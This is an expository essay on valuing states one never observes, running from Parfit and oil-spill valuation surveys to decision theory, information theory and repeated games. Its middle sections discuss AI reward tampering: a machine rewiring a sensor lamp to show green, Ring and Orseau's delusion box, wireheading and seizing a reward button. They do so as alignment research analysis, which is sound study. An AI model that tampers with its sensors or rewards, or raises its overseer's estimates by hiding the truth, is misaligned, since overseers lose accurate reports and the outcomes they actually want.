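In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines talking to a stranger on a train. She describes her ambitions, and he comes to strongly want her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again. In another version, the stranger has what seems to be a fatal disease. Parfit wants her to recover, and she does, long after he has forgotten her. He finds it implausible that her recovery makes his own life go better.

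Parfit concluded that it can, on theories that say a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires come true. Bostrom's *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* examines such a theory, on which a desire is satisfied when what the person wanted is the case, whether or not they ever find out. In his example, Alice and Bob live for only two hours, and long afterwards someone paints a wall. Alice wanted it yellow the whole time, while Bob wanted it blue for the first hour and green for the second. If satisfying a desire is good for the person who had it, Bostrom argues, the painter should choose yellow, because Alice wanted yellow for 120 minutes and Bob wanted each of his colours for only 60. He acknowledges that one might think the colour doesn't matter, since neither of them will ever know it, but sets this aside to work out what the theory implies.

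Even if the painter has some reason to choose yellow, yellow paint may not benefit Alice. Parfit considered limiting the theory to desires about one's own life. The stranger's cure would then not benefit the person who wanted it, but some other events that a person never observes could still be good or bad for him. Parfit imagines an exile who tried hard to bring up his children well and will never hear of them again. If their lives go badly, partly because of his mistakes, he has failed at something that was a large part of his own life. On this version of the theory, his children's troubles are bad for him even though he never learns of them.

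The gardener's case falls between the exile's and that of Parfit's stranger. Planting the trees was her own project, as raising the children was the exile's, but it took her only an afternoon. A council adding up everyone's welfare would have to decide whether to include her unseen loss. It might also have to leave out Parfit's wish for the stranger, because otherwise the stranger's cure would count twice, as a benefit to her and to Parfit. The council's decisions don't affect what the gardener or Parfit should choose by their own standards, since a utility function can represent everything people want, including what they want for others.

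### How economists price what people will never see

In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), the economist John Krutilla observed that some people value the mere existence of wild places and rare species. They may never visit Alaska, but would feel a loss if its wilderness disappeared. Economists now call this **existence value**, the value people place on something apart from any use they make of it.

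Existence value is difficult to infer from purchases. Suppose a shopper's utility is the sum of one part that depends on the goods she buys and another that depends on the condition of an Alaskan bay:

U = v(goods) + w(bay)

Her purchases don't affect the bay, so at any given prices she buys the same bread and cheese whether the bay is clean or covered in oil. Afriat's method could recover a utility function that fits her purchases, but they would be the same whatever *w* was. Some behaviour, such as giving to conservation charities, does provide evidence, but someone who cares about conservation can still leave others to pay for it.

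Economists therefore ask people directly, in contingent valuation surveys. They try to find the most the shopper would pay to keep the bay clean. If she paid that amount, she would have fewer goods and a clean bay, which she ranks equally with having all her goods and an oily bay.

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and colleagues surveyed American households for the state of Alaska and published the results in 1992. After the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a team that again included Carson ran a larger survey. *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets* (2017), by Bishop, Boyle and colleagues, summarises that survey.

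| | *Exxon Valdez* | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,043 people across the United States | More than 3,600 American adults |
| Question | Would you vote for escort ships to prevent a similar spill over the next ten years, if your household had to pay a one-off tax? | Would you vote for a programme to prevent another such spill, if your household had to pay a one-off tax? |
| Payment per household | $31 (median) | $153 (mean) |
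| Total for all households | $2.8 billion | $17.2 billion |

Interviewers told each person what the tax would be, rather than asking them to name a price. They varied the amount from person to person and estimated the typical limit from how support fell as the tax rose. The totals also depend on the choice of average. Adding up what all households would pay requires the mean. A later analysis of the Alaskan survey gave a cautious estimate of about $54 for the mean, for a total of nearly $4.9 billion.

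Critics doubted that these answers measured the value of anything in Alaska or the Gulf, partly because people can be remarkably insensitive to scale. In research that Exxon funded, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to prevent migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. It is reasonable to value each additional bird less, because the first thousand may matter more than the last. But even if the value rose only with the square root of the number, saving 100 times as many birds should be worth 10 times as much, and people offered only 1.1 times as much.

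Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch offered an explanation in *Valuing Public Goods* (1992). They asked some people how much they would pay towards various causes, and others how much satisfaction they would get from contributing. The two groups ranked the causes very similarly. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for moral satisfaction, which can be about the same however many birds a contribution saves. If so, the surveys measure an experience of the respondents after all. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in 1994 that the answers do not express stable preferences, and so should not be used to assess damages.

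Defenders of the surveys replied that the bird study was a poor test because it also described the dead birds as a percentage of the population. The three figures ranged only from much less than 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, so people who attended to the percentages would have seen three small losses. In 1997 Carson reviewed other studies that had given different groups different amounts of the same good, and found a response to scale in most of them. In the Deepwater Horizon survey, people who read about a shorter list of injuries to wildlife and the coast would pay $136 on average, compared with $153 for the full list. The difference is in the right direction, but nobody has an independent figure for how large it should have been.

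The evidence about moral satisfaction is ambiguous for the reason Butler gave. People who care more about seabirds than about parks will get more satisfaction from helping seabirds, so the two rankings should match even if the birds are what they value. The form of the question also matters, because a vote for a tax on everyone is less like a personal gift than a donation is, and should give less moral satisfaction. In 1993 a panel of economists led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the American government that carefully designed surveys could provide a starting point for assessing such damages in court, including the loss of existence value. The panel recommended asking questions in the form of a vote and testing whether the answers were sensitive to scale.

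But the surveys were not designed to separate concern for the birds from a wish not to hear about dead ones. People who will never see the Gulf of Mexico can still see an oil spill on the news. A survey could ask them how much they would pay for a programme that allowed the spill but prevented any report of it. An answer close to $153 would suggest that they resemble the gardener who cared only about her own experience, while an answer close to nothing would suggest that they care about the birds themselves, as in the two-pill case.

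### When an unseen region should change a local choice

Suppose that people may care about places they will never observe. It doesn't follow that they need to think about those places when they act. If utility is a sum over regions, as in Turner's divided universe, the far region drops out of every comparison, however much it holds. (News of a distant place can still matter in another way, if a storm there makes a storm here more likely.)

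This changes when the value of what happens here depends on how much value there is elsewhere. For example, an official governs one of two regions and cannot affect the other. She can secure 40 units of value for her region, or take an even chance of 0 or 100. Her utility is the square root of the total value in both regions, so each extra unit matters less to her as the total grows.

| Value in the other region | Utility with a sure 40 | Expected utility of the gamble | Better choice |
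|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √40 ≈ 6.32 | ½√0 + ½√100 = 5 | Sure 40 |
| 22.5 | √62.5 ≈ 7.91 | ½√22.5 + ½√122.5 ≈ 7.91 | Equal |
| 1,000 | √1,040 ≈ 32.25 | ½√1,000 + ½√1,100 ≈ 32.39 | Gamble |

If the other region is empty, losing the gamble leaves nothing anywhere, so she should play safe. If it holds 1,000, the possible totals are all fairly close together. The square root is almost linear over that range, so she should take the gamble for its higher average of 50.

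She need not know how much the other region holds. Suppose she thinks it contains either 0 or 1,000, independently of the result of her gamble. Compared with playing safe, gambling gives her 1.32 less expected utility if the other region is empty and 0.15 more if it is full. The loss is about nine times the gain, so she should gamble only if her credence that the region is full exceeds about 0.9. Her best local choice therefore depends on her belief about a place she will never see or influence.

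Adding the regions together is not the only rule that keeps them separate. Let *x* be what happens here and *r* what happens there. The other region can be ignored whenever utility has the form

u(x, r) = a(r) + b(r) × v(x), with b(r) always positive,

as long as her acts don't affect *r* and the local risks are independent of it. The other region then only changes the zero and the unit of her utility scale. A simple sum is the case in which b(r) is always 1. No functions *a*, *b* and *v* can turn the square root of a total into this form, because the other region changes how averse she is to local risks.

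Some ethical theories create the same dependence even when no risk is involved. In *Average utilitarianism is non-local*, Halberstadt (2022) objects that if the goal is to raise average happiness, the decision to have a child depends on whether there are sentient aliens a billion light years away. Suppose that ten people here have a happiness of 6 each and a new child would have 5. If nobody else exists, the child lowers the average from 6 to about 5.91. But if another 990 beings far away have a happiness of 2 each, the child raises the average from 2.040 to about 2.043. Halberstadt considers this absurd, and adds that nobody could do the calculation, since it requires knowing the contents of the whole universe.

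The second complaint is weaker than the first. Commenters pointed out that every theory that judges acts by their results depends on distant effects that nobody can fully know, and that people reason about those effects with credences, as they could about aliens. Other commenters proposed averaging only over the beings one can affect, or over one's own future light cone, the part of space and time that a signal sent from here and now could reach. Halberstadt answered that such a definition would be arbitrary. Another commenter objected that people in different places would then get different averages for the same event, so the theory would no longer provide one objective total.

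What someone can achieve locally may depend on what exists elsewhere, which is a problem for the more general proposal that people should only care about what they can affect. Suppose that the gardener's seedlings might be the last of their species, and that the survival of the species anywhere is worth an extra 20 to her, on top of the 10 for a large grove or 6 for a small one. If no others exist, the shore has an expected utility of 8 + 0.8 × 20 = 24, and the hill, where the trees are safe from storms, has 6 + 20 = 26. If the species already grows securely on some other island, she gets the extra 20 either way, so the shore has 28 and the hill 26. She should therefore plant on the shore if her credence that the species grows securely elsewhere is above one half, and on the hill if it is below, although she cannot affect the trees on the other island and will never find out whether they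 are there.

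## Can a utility over hidden states be replaced by one over observations?

The gardener will never see the other island, so it can influence her choice only through her credence about it, which comes from what she has observed. This suggests a way to defend the view that utility is calculated from observations. Every utility function over hidden states has a counterpart over observations that leads to the same choices, provided that the counterpart also takes account of the agent's own actions.

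### Averaging over what the agent cannot see

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people mostly care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. A commenter suggested that it might help to measure, from an agent's behaviour, how local its goals are. The reply was that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent that cares about hidden things from one that cares only about its own observations and actions.

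The argument divides everything in the agent's model of the world into observations O, actions A and hidden states H. The agent has seen some observations *o* and picks the action *a* with the highest value of

E[u(O, A, H) | o, do(a)]

Here E stands for an average weighted by the agent's credences. The notation do(a) means that the agent treats its action as something it brings about, not as a clue to whatever might have caused it. One can take this average in two stages. For each complete record of observations and actions, first average the utility over the hidden states that might lie behind it:

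u′(O, A) = E[u(O, A, H) | O, A]

Averaging u′ over the records that might result from *a* gives each action *a* the same expected utility as before. An agent that maximises u′ therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises *u*, even though u′ doesn't take hidden states as an input.

Suppose a warden looks after a colony of bats in a cave that nobody can enter. Her utility is 10 if the colony is alive and 0 if it is dead, and she assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. A sensor inside the cave controls a lamp at the entrance. The lamp shows green with probability 0.9 if the colony is alive and 0.2 if it is dead, and otherwise it shows red.

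Her credence that the colony is alive and the lamp is green is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and her credence that the colony is dead and the lamp is green is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. When she sees green, her credence that the bats are alive rises to 0.45/0.55, or 0.818, so u′ assigns green a value of 8.18. By the same method, red has a value of 1.11. Before she looks, the expected value is 0.55 × 8.18 + 0.45 × 1.11 = 5, the same as the cave's value to her without the lamp.

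A second warden cares about the bats just as much, but starts with a credence of only 0.2 that they are alive.

| | First warden (credence 0.5) | Second warden (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Live colony | 10 | 10 |
| Dead colony | 0 | 0 |
| Green lamp | 8.18 | 5.29 |
| Red lamp | 1.11 | 0.30 |

The bottom two rows combine what each warden wants with what she believes. Those rows alone don't show whether the second warden thinks the bats are less likely to be alive or cares less about them. The bets of the wife with the sick husband had the same ambiguity.

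The replacement still works when new evidence arrives. If the first warden reads in the newspaper that a disease has reached the valley, the report becomes part of her record, and u′ already assigns a value to a green lamp after such a report. But if she decides, without new evidence, that her starting credence was foolish, she needs a new u′, even though she wants the same thing as before.

The replacement also loses the distinction between expected and realised utility. When the lamp is green, u′ is 8.18 whether the bats are alive or dead, but the warden's realised utility under *u* is 0 if they are dead. An observer who only wants to predict her choices can ignore this difference, but it matters to the warden, who would regard the bats' deaths as a failure even if the lamp were green.

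### Reward on beliefs

Engineers have long used the same averaging. A robot in a warehouse may have to plan without knowing exactly where it is, and the usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a problem, the hidden state changes in response to the agent's actions, the agent receives only imperfect signals about it, and the reward depends on the hidden state. To solve it, one replaces the hidden state with a belief state, which is the agent's credence in each possible hidden state, and gives each belief state the average reward:

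reward(b) = sum over states *s* of b(s) × reward(s)

For the warden, this is 10 times her credence that the bats are alive. Both wardens can use this rule, because their different starting points affect only the credence they put into it. But the value of a green lamp was different for each of them.

Beliefs are also much more compact than records. If the warden takes one of two actions and sees one of two colours on each of 20 days, there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible records, and u′ must assign a value to each. Her belief is a single number that she can update daily. After two green lamps in a row it is 0.953 (if the sensor's errors on different days are independent), so the cave is worth 9.53. In practice, anyone writing down u′ would start from the two values for live and dead bats and calculate the rest.

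The reward is proportional to the warden's credence, so she can't expect to gain anything just by looking at the lamp. Her credence might rise to 0.818 or fall to 0.111, but it will average 0.5. An anxious warden whose reward is 10 times the square of her credence gets 2.5 without the lamp and an average of about 3.74 with it. She would therefore give up some reward to see the lamp even if she could do nothing for the bats. No utility function over live and dead colonies alone would lead her to do that.

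We can therefore describe anyone who cares about the bats as caring about records of observations and actions, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Behaviour can count against the claim that someone cares only about the bats, though it can never prove that claim.

### When the agent controls the lamp

Suppose the warden can rewire the lamp so that it always shows green. She then learns nothing from a green lamp, so her credence stays at 0.5 and the value of "green, after I rewired it" is 5. Rewiring the lamp does not raise her utility, because u′ depends on her actions as well as on the colour.

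Suppose someone builds a machine to take over from her, and gives it a fixed score of 8.18 for green and 1.11 for red. These values are right as long as the lamp hasn't been rewired. But the machine's expected score is 5 if it leaves the lamp alone and 8.18 if it rewires the lamp to always show green, so it does the rewiring. The designer's mistake was to drop the actions from u′.

So far, rewiring the lamp neither helps nor harms the warden, since the cave is worth 5 to her either way. She has a reason to keep the original wiring only if she can use what the lamp shows. Suppose that after looking at the lamp she can bring in bats from elsewhere, which guarantees a live colony but lowers her utility by 3. With the original wiring, she does this only when the lamp is red, because when it is green the cave is worth 8.18 as it is and only 10 − 3 = 7 if she restocks it.

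| | Lamp left honest | Lamp rewired to green | Bats alive under the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden, using u′ | 7.65 (restocks if red) | 7 (always restocks) | 90% |
| Machine, using fixed scores | 5 (never restocks) | 8.18 (never restocks) | 50% |

The warden would lose 0.65 by rewiring the lamp, because she would then have to pay for new bats even when the old ones were healthy.

Another mistake is to treat the agent's actions as evidence about the hidden state when they are not. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An agent learns from the records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box, so in those records, opening box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1. If the agent interprets its own choices in the same way, it will believe the prize is in whichever box it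 chooses. With a reward of 1 for the prize and −1 for the frog, it expects 1 from either box, when the correct average is 0. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the expert knew that location. An agent that chooses on the basis of its own observations learns nothing more about the hidden state from its choice.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a device that lets an artificial agent tamper with its observations before it receives them, and argued that many kinds of agent would use it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes this "delusion box" and their argument. The warden's rewired lamp is a simple version that turns every colour into green.

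Their main argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximize a reward that it receives as part of each observation. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1, the box would supply 1 every time, and the agent would average *r* without using it. If *p* is the agent's credence that such a box exists, using the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). With *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, these bounds are 0.9 and 0.55. The agent should use the box whenever *p* is above 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 0.67 for *r* = 0.5. If the box exists, the agent can raise *p* as high as it likes by exploring.

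Ring and Orseau made a related argument that agents pursuing a goal defined by their observations would use the delusion box. Agents that try to predict their observations would use it too, because its output is easier to predict than the world, as Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, since it may learn little from signals produced by code it supplied itself. Ring and Orseau wrote these arguments formally, but Hibbard points out that they are not complete proofs.

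Daniel Dewey argued in the same year that agents built to maximise a reward would change their surroundings to get it, whether or not they did what their designers wanted. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe Dewey's alternative in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on. Dewey's agent predicts where each plan would lead and evaluates the prediction with its current utility function. If the plan is to seize the button that delivers rewards, the agent uses that function to evaluate a future with a stolen button, rather than counting the reward the button would then deliver. The designers don't need to know the right utility function in advance, because the agent can start with several candidates and adjust the probability it assigns to each as it learns.

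Demski and Garrabrant report that this change removes the problem of the agent seizing its reward. But the function must depend on what the agent has done to its sensors as well as on what it observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a fixed function of its observations alone, and they argue that it still uses the delusion box.

Hibbard's proposal shows how to include this. The agent first uses its history of observations and actions, *h*, to learn a model of the world, *q*. The designer defines utility on the hidden states in that model. If *z* is a possible history of those hidden states, the utility of *h* is

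u(h) = sum over *z* of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

This is the same averaging that appears in the comment on Wentworth's post about nine years later. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy, based on a model of his house built from earlier observations. A film on television doesn't mislead him about the dogs because he knows it is make-believe, so he updates his model of a fictional world instead.

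He then works through two small artificial worlds. In one, a hidden switch keeps its position for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position, and it can overwrite its own observations of the switch. If it keeps watching, it knows the answer on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites what it sees, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. In the other world, the agent has to infer an unobserved variable from two observed ones. It again does better with unaltered observations, because the usual sequence has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step.

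Hibbard presents these as examples, not as a proof for agents in general, and notes an exception. In a world without chance, an agent that has learnt an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it has no particular reason to avoid the delusion box. It would neither gain nor lose by deceiving itself, like the warden who could do nothing for the bats.

The designer also has to define utility in terms of a model that the agent has not learnt yet. In one of Hibbard's examples, utility is 1 if John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing.

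Later work kept the idea that a reading can be false. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward an agent observes from an inner reward that it does not receive directly. Each state of the world includes a function that turns the inner reward into the observed one. In an ordinary state the two are equal, but in a state where the agent has tampered with its sensor, which is usually called "wireheading", the observed reward might be 1 whatever the inner reward was. Tom Everitt and colleagues also studied corrupted rewards in 2017. *Embedded Agency* reports their finding that the source of feedback matters a great deal. If an agent learns how good a state is only from a signal within that state, the signal in a corrupt state can wrongly rate that state highly. If the feedback comes from other states, the agent can learn the right values even though some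 of the signals are corrupt.

None of this determines which utility function a designer should give the agent. Demski and Garrabrant also describe how the difficulty can return in another form. An agent that correctly takes its goal to be satisfying human preferences might give people a drug that makes them want only more of the drug, since those preferences would be easier to satisfy.

### Whose beliefs go into the average

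The warden can safely maximise u′ because it uses her own beliefs about her own actions. Giving the same function to an assistant would be dangerous. If the assistant rewires the lamp at night, the warden, unaware of this, sees green in the morning and values the cave at 8.18. An assistant that aims to raise her estimate will rewire the lamp. To serve her, it has to work towards live bats, using its own knowledge of the lamp.

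*The Pointers Problem* begins with an artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from various possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

Wentworth thinks that having people rank the AI's possible actions, instead of the results, would work only if those people were ideal reasoners with accurate models of the world. Real people can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world. For example, someone who had never heard of genes could not usefully rank proposals for genetic engineering.

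The assistant therefore needs the original utility function over live and dead bats. But the warden defines that function in terms of her own model of the world, and the assistant's model may be different and better. The assistant then has to work out what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to "the colony". Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

### When the hidden states turn out not to exist

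A single person can face the same problem when her own model changes. Peter de Blanc wrote in 2011 about "ontological crises", in which an agent discovers that its better model of the world does not include something it values. According to a review of *The Pointers Problem*, de Blanc posed the question for one agent in a partly observed decision problem, while Wentworth asks how to translate between a person's model and a machine's.

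A utility over observations and actions doesn't avoid the crisis, even though lamps and switches remain after most changes of theory. Suppose an earlier warden believed that a spirit lived in the cave and that the lamp showed its mood. She wanted the spirit to be content, so her u′ gave a high value to green. When she stopped believing in the spirit, she could have gone on maximising the same u′, but she would then have spent the rest of her life tending a lamp for the sake of a belief she no longer held.

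Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A commenter saw no crisis in this, since one can want ghosts to be happy if they exist while believing that they don't. The averaging supports this view, because as someone's credence in ghosts falls to zero, the ghosts' happiness stops affecting the average and the rest of the utility function stays the same.

Another commenter replied with a harder case. Suppose someone justifies almost everything they do by saying that it makes their ancestors happy, and then stops believing that the ancestors are still around. They could respond in at least four ways:

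- give up everything they valued for the ancestors' sake;
- value the same things as before, for their own sake;
- keep "making the ancestors happy" as a more abstract ideal; or
- keep most of their values, but revise those that the belief had distorted.

The old utility function cannot determine which response is right, because it included only the ancestors' happiness and had no separate values for the other things. One commenter argued that an outsider should not decide either, since people also care about how they deal with such a discovery. An AI acting on their behalf should learn how they think such changes ought to go.

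The review offers a formal solution for less drastic cases. It defines the rewards on a coarse model that never changes. Each more detailed theory that the agent might come to believe must include a map from its own states to those of the coarse model. For the warden, the coarse states are "colony alive" and "colony dead". If she learns biochemistry, she can describe the cave in far more detail, and the map assigns each detailed state to one of the two. Her utility function stays the same, although she didn't know the correct theory when she started.

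The coarse model must leave many probabilities open, or it would conflict with the better theories. The reviewer also acknowledges an unsolved problem with theories that no observation could tell apart. Suppose the sensor responds to bats in one theory and to something that imitates them perfectly in another, so that both theories always predict the same colours. The lamp's value to the warden will then always depend partly on her initial credences.

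### Demski's case against worlds

Demski raised a more basic objection in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, the possible worlds that an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe. The agent's utility is a function of these worlds, and a computer could calculate the utility of any world to any desired precision.

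On this view, if someone values beauty and the world consists of quarks, the utility function must contain a procedure for detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski finds it more natural to start with whatever the agent can think about, so he uses Jeffrey's theory, which gives utilities to propositions, or events. The warden can give "the colony is alive" a utility of 10 and "the lamp is green" a utility of 8.18 even if every event can be described further and there is no complete description of the universe for either number to refer to.

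Demski gives up the distinction between the utility of a complete world and an expected utility calculated from it, because on his view all utilities are the agent's own estimates. He does not propose replacing hidden states with observations, and the warden can still value the bats.

His argument against the third part uses an agent that can push a button on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, whenever it happens, and never pushing it is worth −10. A string of digits can represent a world, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. A program that searches the string for a 1 will never finish if there isn't one, and however many zeros it has read, the next digit might be a 1. No program can calculate this utility function for every world, so reductive utility rules it out, even though the preference is easy to understand.

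The agent can still calculate expected utilities as it goes along. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.1 that it will never push the button and 0.45 that it will push it on the first day, with the credence halving for each later day. Its expected utility is 8 at the start, about 0.6 after three days without a push, and about −9.8 after ten. An agent that reasoned this way would push the button at once. Demski uses the example only to show that an agent can calculate expected utilities without being able to evaluate a whole world. The example doesn't solve the deeper puzzle of an agent that always trusts itself to push the button tomorrow.

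A reviewer on the same page agrees that a utility function over quarks is a bad idea, but sees no need to abandon utility functions, because one can define them over people or paperclips instead. The coarse model with its maps is one way to do this. The reviewer thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. Demski would have to say what language the propositions are in and how their values change with new observations, and then prove that the result gives useful guidance.

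The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utilities that a computer can't calculate, and shows that Jeffrey's theory doesn't always make them manageable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps. This process is easy to simulate for any number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program eventually stops. No program can calculate this number, known as Chaitin's constant, so the agent can't calculate its expected utility either. In Demski's example, the agent could do so only because the probabilities were simple.

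This is a strong reply to the argument about computability, and Demski later conceded part of it. In a comment that appears to be his, he says he set up a "false dichotomy" for illustration. He had wanted to argue separately that beliefs can be about events without worlds, that utilities can be too, and that utilities no computer can calculate seem less strange once one thinks of them this way. One can accept the second point without the third.

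The two also disagreed about whether a person's values fit into a single coarse model. Demski pointed out that people may value things under descriptions that mention different objects, such as an economist's and a hippie's descriptions of society. Reconciling these descriptions takes philosophical work that may never be finished, so there might never be a final list of states for a utility function to cover. The reviewer replied that this is a fact about people, whose preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. An AI would have to learn how these preferences change by studying people, since no general theory of rational choice would predict it.

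## Does utility tell the agent anything about a distant state?

However the warden writes her utility function, she has to evaluate the cave with the evidence she already has. But in Turner's original remark about the divided universe, the maker was supposed to learn about the far half from its utility. Whether this is possible depends on how much one variable can reveal about another, which information theory measures in bits.

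### What an emigrant can learn about home

An emigrant cares about the region she left. It is equally likely to be in a good state, worth 10 to her, or a bad one, worth 0. If her credence in the good state is *c*, her uncertainty in bits is

H(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂ (1 − c)

This is 1 bit when *c* is 0.5, as for a fair coin toss, and 0 when she is certain. The **mutual information** between the region's state S and an observation O is the amount by which seeing O reduces this uncertainty on average:

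I(S; O) = uncertainty before seeing O − average uncertainty after seeing O

Give her a lamp like the one outside the bat cave, which shows green with probability 0.9 if the region is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Like the first warden's, her credence is 0.818 after green, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, and 0.111 after red, which leaves 0.50. Green appears 55 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.60 bits. The lamp therefore provides about 0.40 bits. (A single reading can make someone less sure. Had she started with a credence of 0.2, green would have moved her to 0.529, which is nearly an even chance.)

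Her expected utility is therefore also the same as the warden's, 8.18 after green and 1.11 after red. By the **data-processing inequality**, this number cannot hold more information about the region than the lamp does. If U is calculated from O, with no further input from the region, then

I(S; U) ≤ I(S; O)

Someone who sees the lamp can work out the agent's utility from the lamp's colour, so seeing the utility as well would tell him nothing more about the region. He therefore knows at least as much about the region as someone who sees only the utility.

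Expected utility can be less informative than the letter it is computed from. If the region might also be in a middling state worth 5, a letter reporting that state would give the agent an expected utility of 5. So would a letter saying that the region was equally likely to be good or bad. Someone who saw only the 5 could not tell which letter had arrived.

| What reaches the emigrant | Information about the region | Added by calculating her utility |
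|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The lamp | 0.40 bits | 0 bits |
| A screen showing her realised utility | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The screen in the last row shows a utility of 10 or 0, and she learns the state of the region from it. She didn't calculate that number. Something in the region must have registered its state and sent the result, so the screen is an observation, like a lamp that is always accurate. She also can't use the number to distinguish between states with the same utility. If the region could be good in eight equally likely ways, all worth 10 to her, she would still need 3 bits to know which one it was after seeing a 10.

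Such a screen would also break the separation in Turner's example. One commenter on *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* pointed out that no information can come back from the machine's half, because the machine could affect people through it. The maker then can't correct the machine in response to what it does, and has to get its goals right the first time.

The inequality describes an agent who draws every conclusion her evidence supports. A real emigrant who knew how often the lamp was wrong, but had never done the sum, might be surprised by 8.18. She would have learnt, in the ordinary sense, what her evidence implied, but she would have received no new fact from the region.

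### A change that sends no signal

If the emigrant has no lamp or screen and the region goes from good to bad overnight, her realised utility drops from 10 to 0 at once, however far away she lives. Nothing has to travel to her, just as a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies at sea, weeks before a ship brings the news. The emigrant's expected utility, like the gardener's after the storm, stays the same until she hears the news.

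Without a signal, the emigrant knows neither the region's state nor her realised utility, and her best estimate of that utility remains 5 whatever has happened. Turner's remark seems plausible because the mutual information between the state and her realised utility is 1 bit, and the two always change together. But two variables can share information that nobody has. The top face of a coin in a sealed box carries 1 bit about the bottom face, even though a person outside the box knows neither.

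### Learning from someone else's expected utility

The emigrant's utility for the region adds nothing to her own evidence, but it may still inform her brother, who hasn't seen the lamp. If she tells him that the region is now worth 8.18 to her, and he knows that she values its two possible states at 10 and 0, he can infer that her credence in the good state is 0.818. He gains the lamp's 0.40 bits this way and can't gain more, because his information comes from the lamp through her.

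He also needs to know her starting credence. If she had started at 0.2, like the second warden, she would have said 5.29 after green. If he wrongly assumed that she had started at 0.5, he would think she had learnt almost nothing. If he knew her starting credence, he would see that her odds of a good region had risen from 1:4 to 9:8, so her evidence had multiplied them by 4.5. Applying the same factor to his own even odds would give him a credence of 0.818.

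If the emigrant forgets the colour of the lamp but finds 8.18 in her diary, she can learn the colour from that entry, just as her brother learnt it from her.

### Payoffs as signals in repeated games

Game theorists call the utility a player receives a payoff, and their models have to specify whether players see it. Wolitzky (2024) discusses this in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lecture slides, using a partnership example based on a textbook by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson. Each period, two partners each decide whether to work or shirk. Neither sees the other's choice, but both see a public signal that is good or bad, such as whether the firm made a sale.

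Wolitzky leaves the signal probabilities as letters. As an example, suppose the signal is good with probability 0.9 if both partners work, 0.6 if one works and 0.3 if neither does. The two middle columns of the table give one partner's average payoffs in the game, and the last two give a set of actual payoffs that would produce those averages.

| Her action | Average if her partner works | Average if her partner shirks | Received after a good signal | Received after a bad signal |
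|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 | −1 | 3 | −7 |
| Shirk | 3 | 0 | 7 | −3 |

If both partners work, for example, she averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−7) = 2. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 9*, gives the general formula:

average payoff = sum over signals *y* of P(y | everyone's actions) × r(own action, y)

Here *r* is the payoff she receives. It depends on her partner's action only through the signal, so once she has seen the signal, she learns nothing more about his action from her payoff. If he is equally likely to work or shirk, and she works, the signal carries about 0.09 bits of information about his action. If she instead received the 2 or the −1 directly, she would learn the full 1 bit.

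Xu notes that a payoff with any other connection to her partner's action could give her private information, which would complicate the analysis a good deal. Wolitzky draws on a method from *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) that lets theorists treat what follows each public signal as a fresh game. The method works for strategies that depend only on signals everyone has seen. Players with private information may hold different beliefs about what has happened, and then the game after a given signal is not the same for all of them.

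The choice of convention affects how well the partners can do. Each is tempted to shirk, but they can discourage it by agreeing that, after a bad signal, they will sometimes stop working for good. Bad signals also occur when both have worked, so they sometimes carry out this threat for nothing. Wolitzky shows that if the partners always act alike, the most each can average in equilibrium is

2 − (1 − p)/(p − q)

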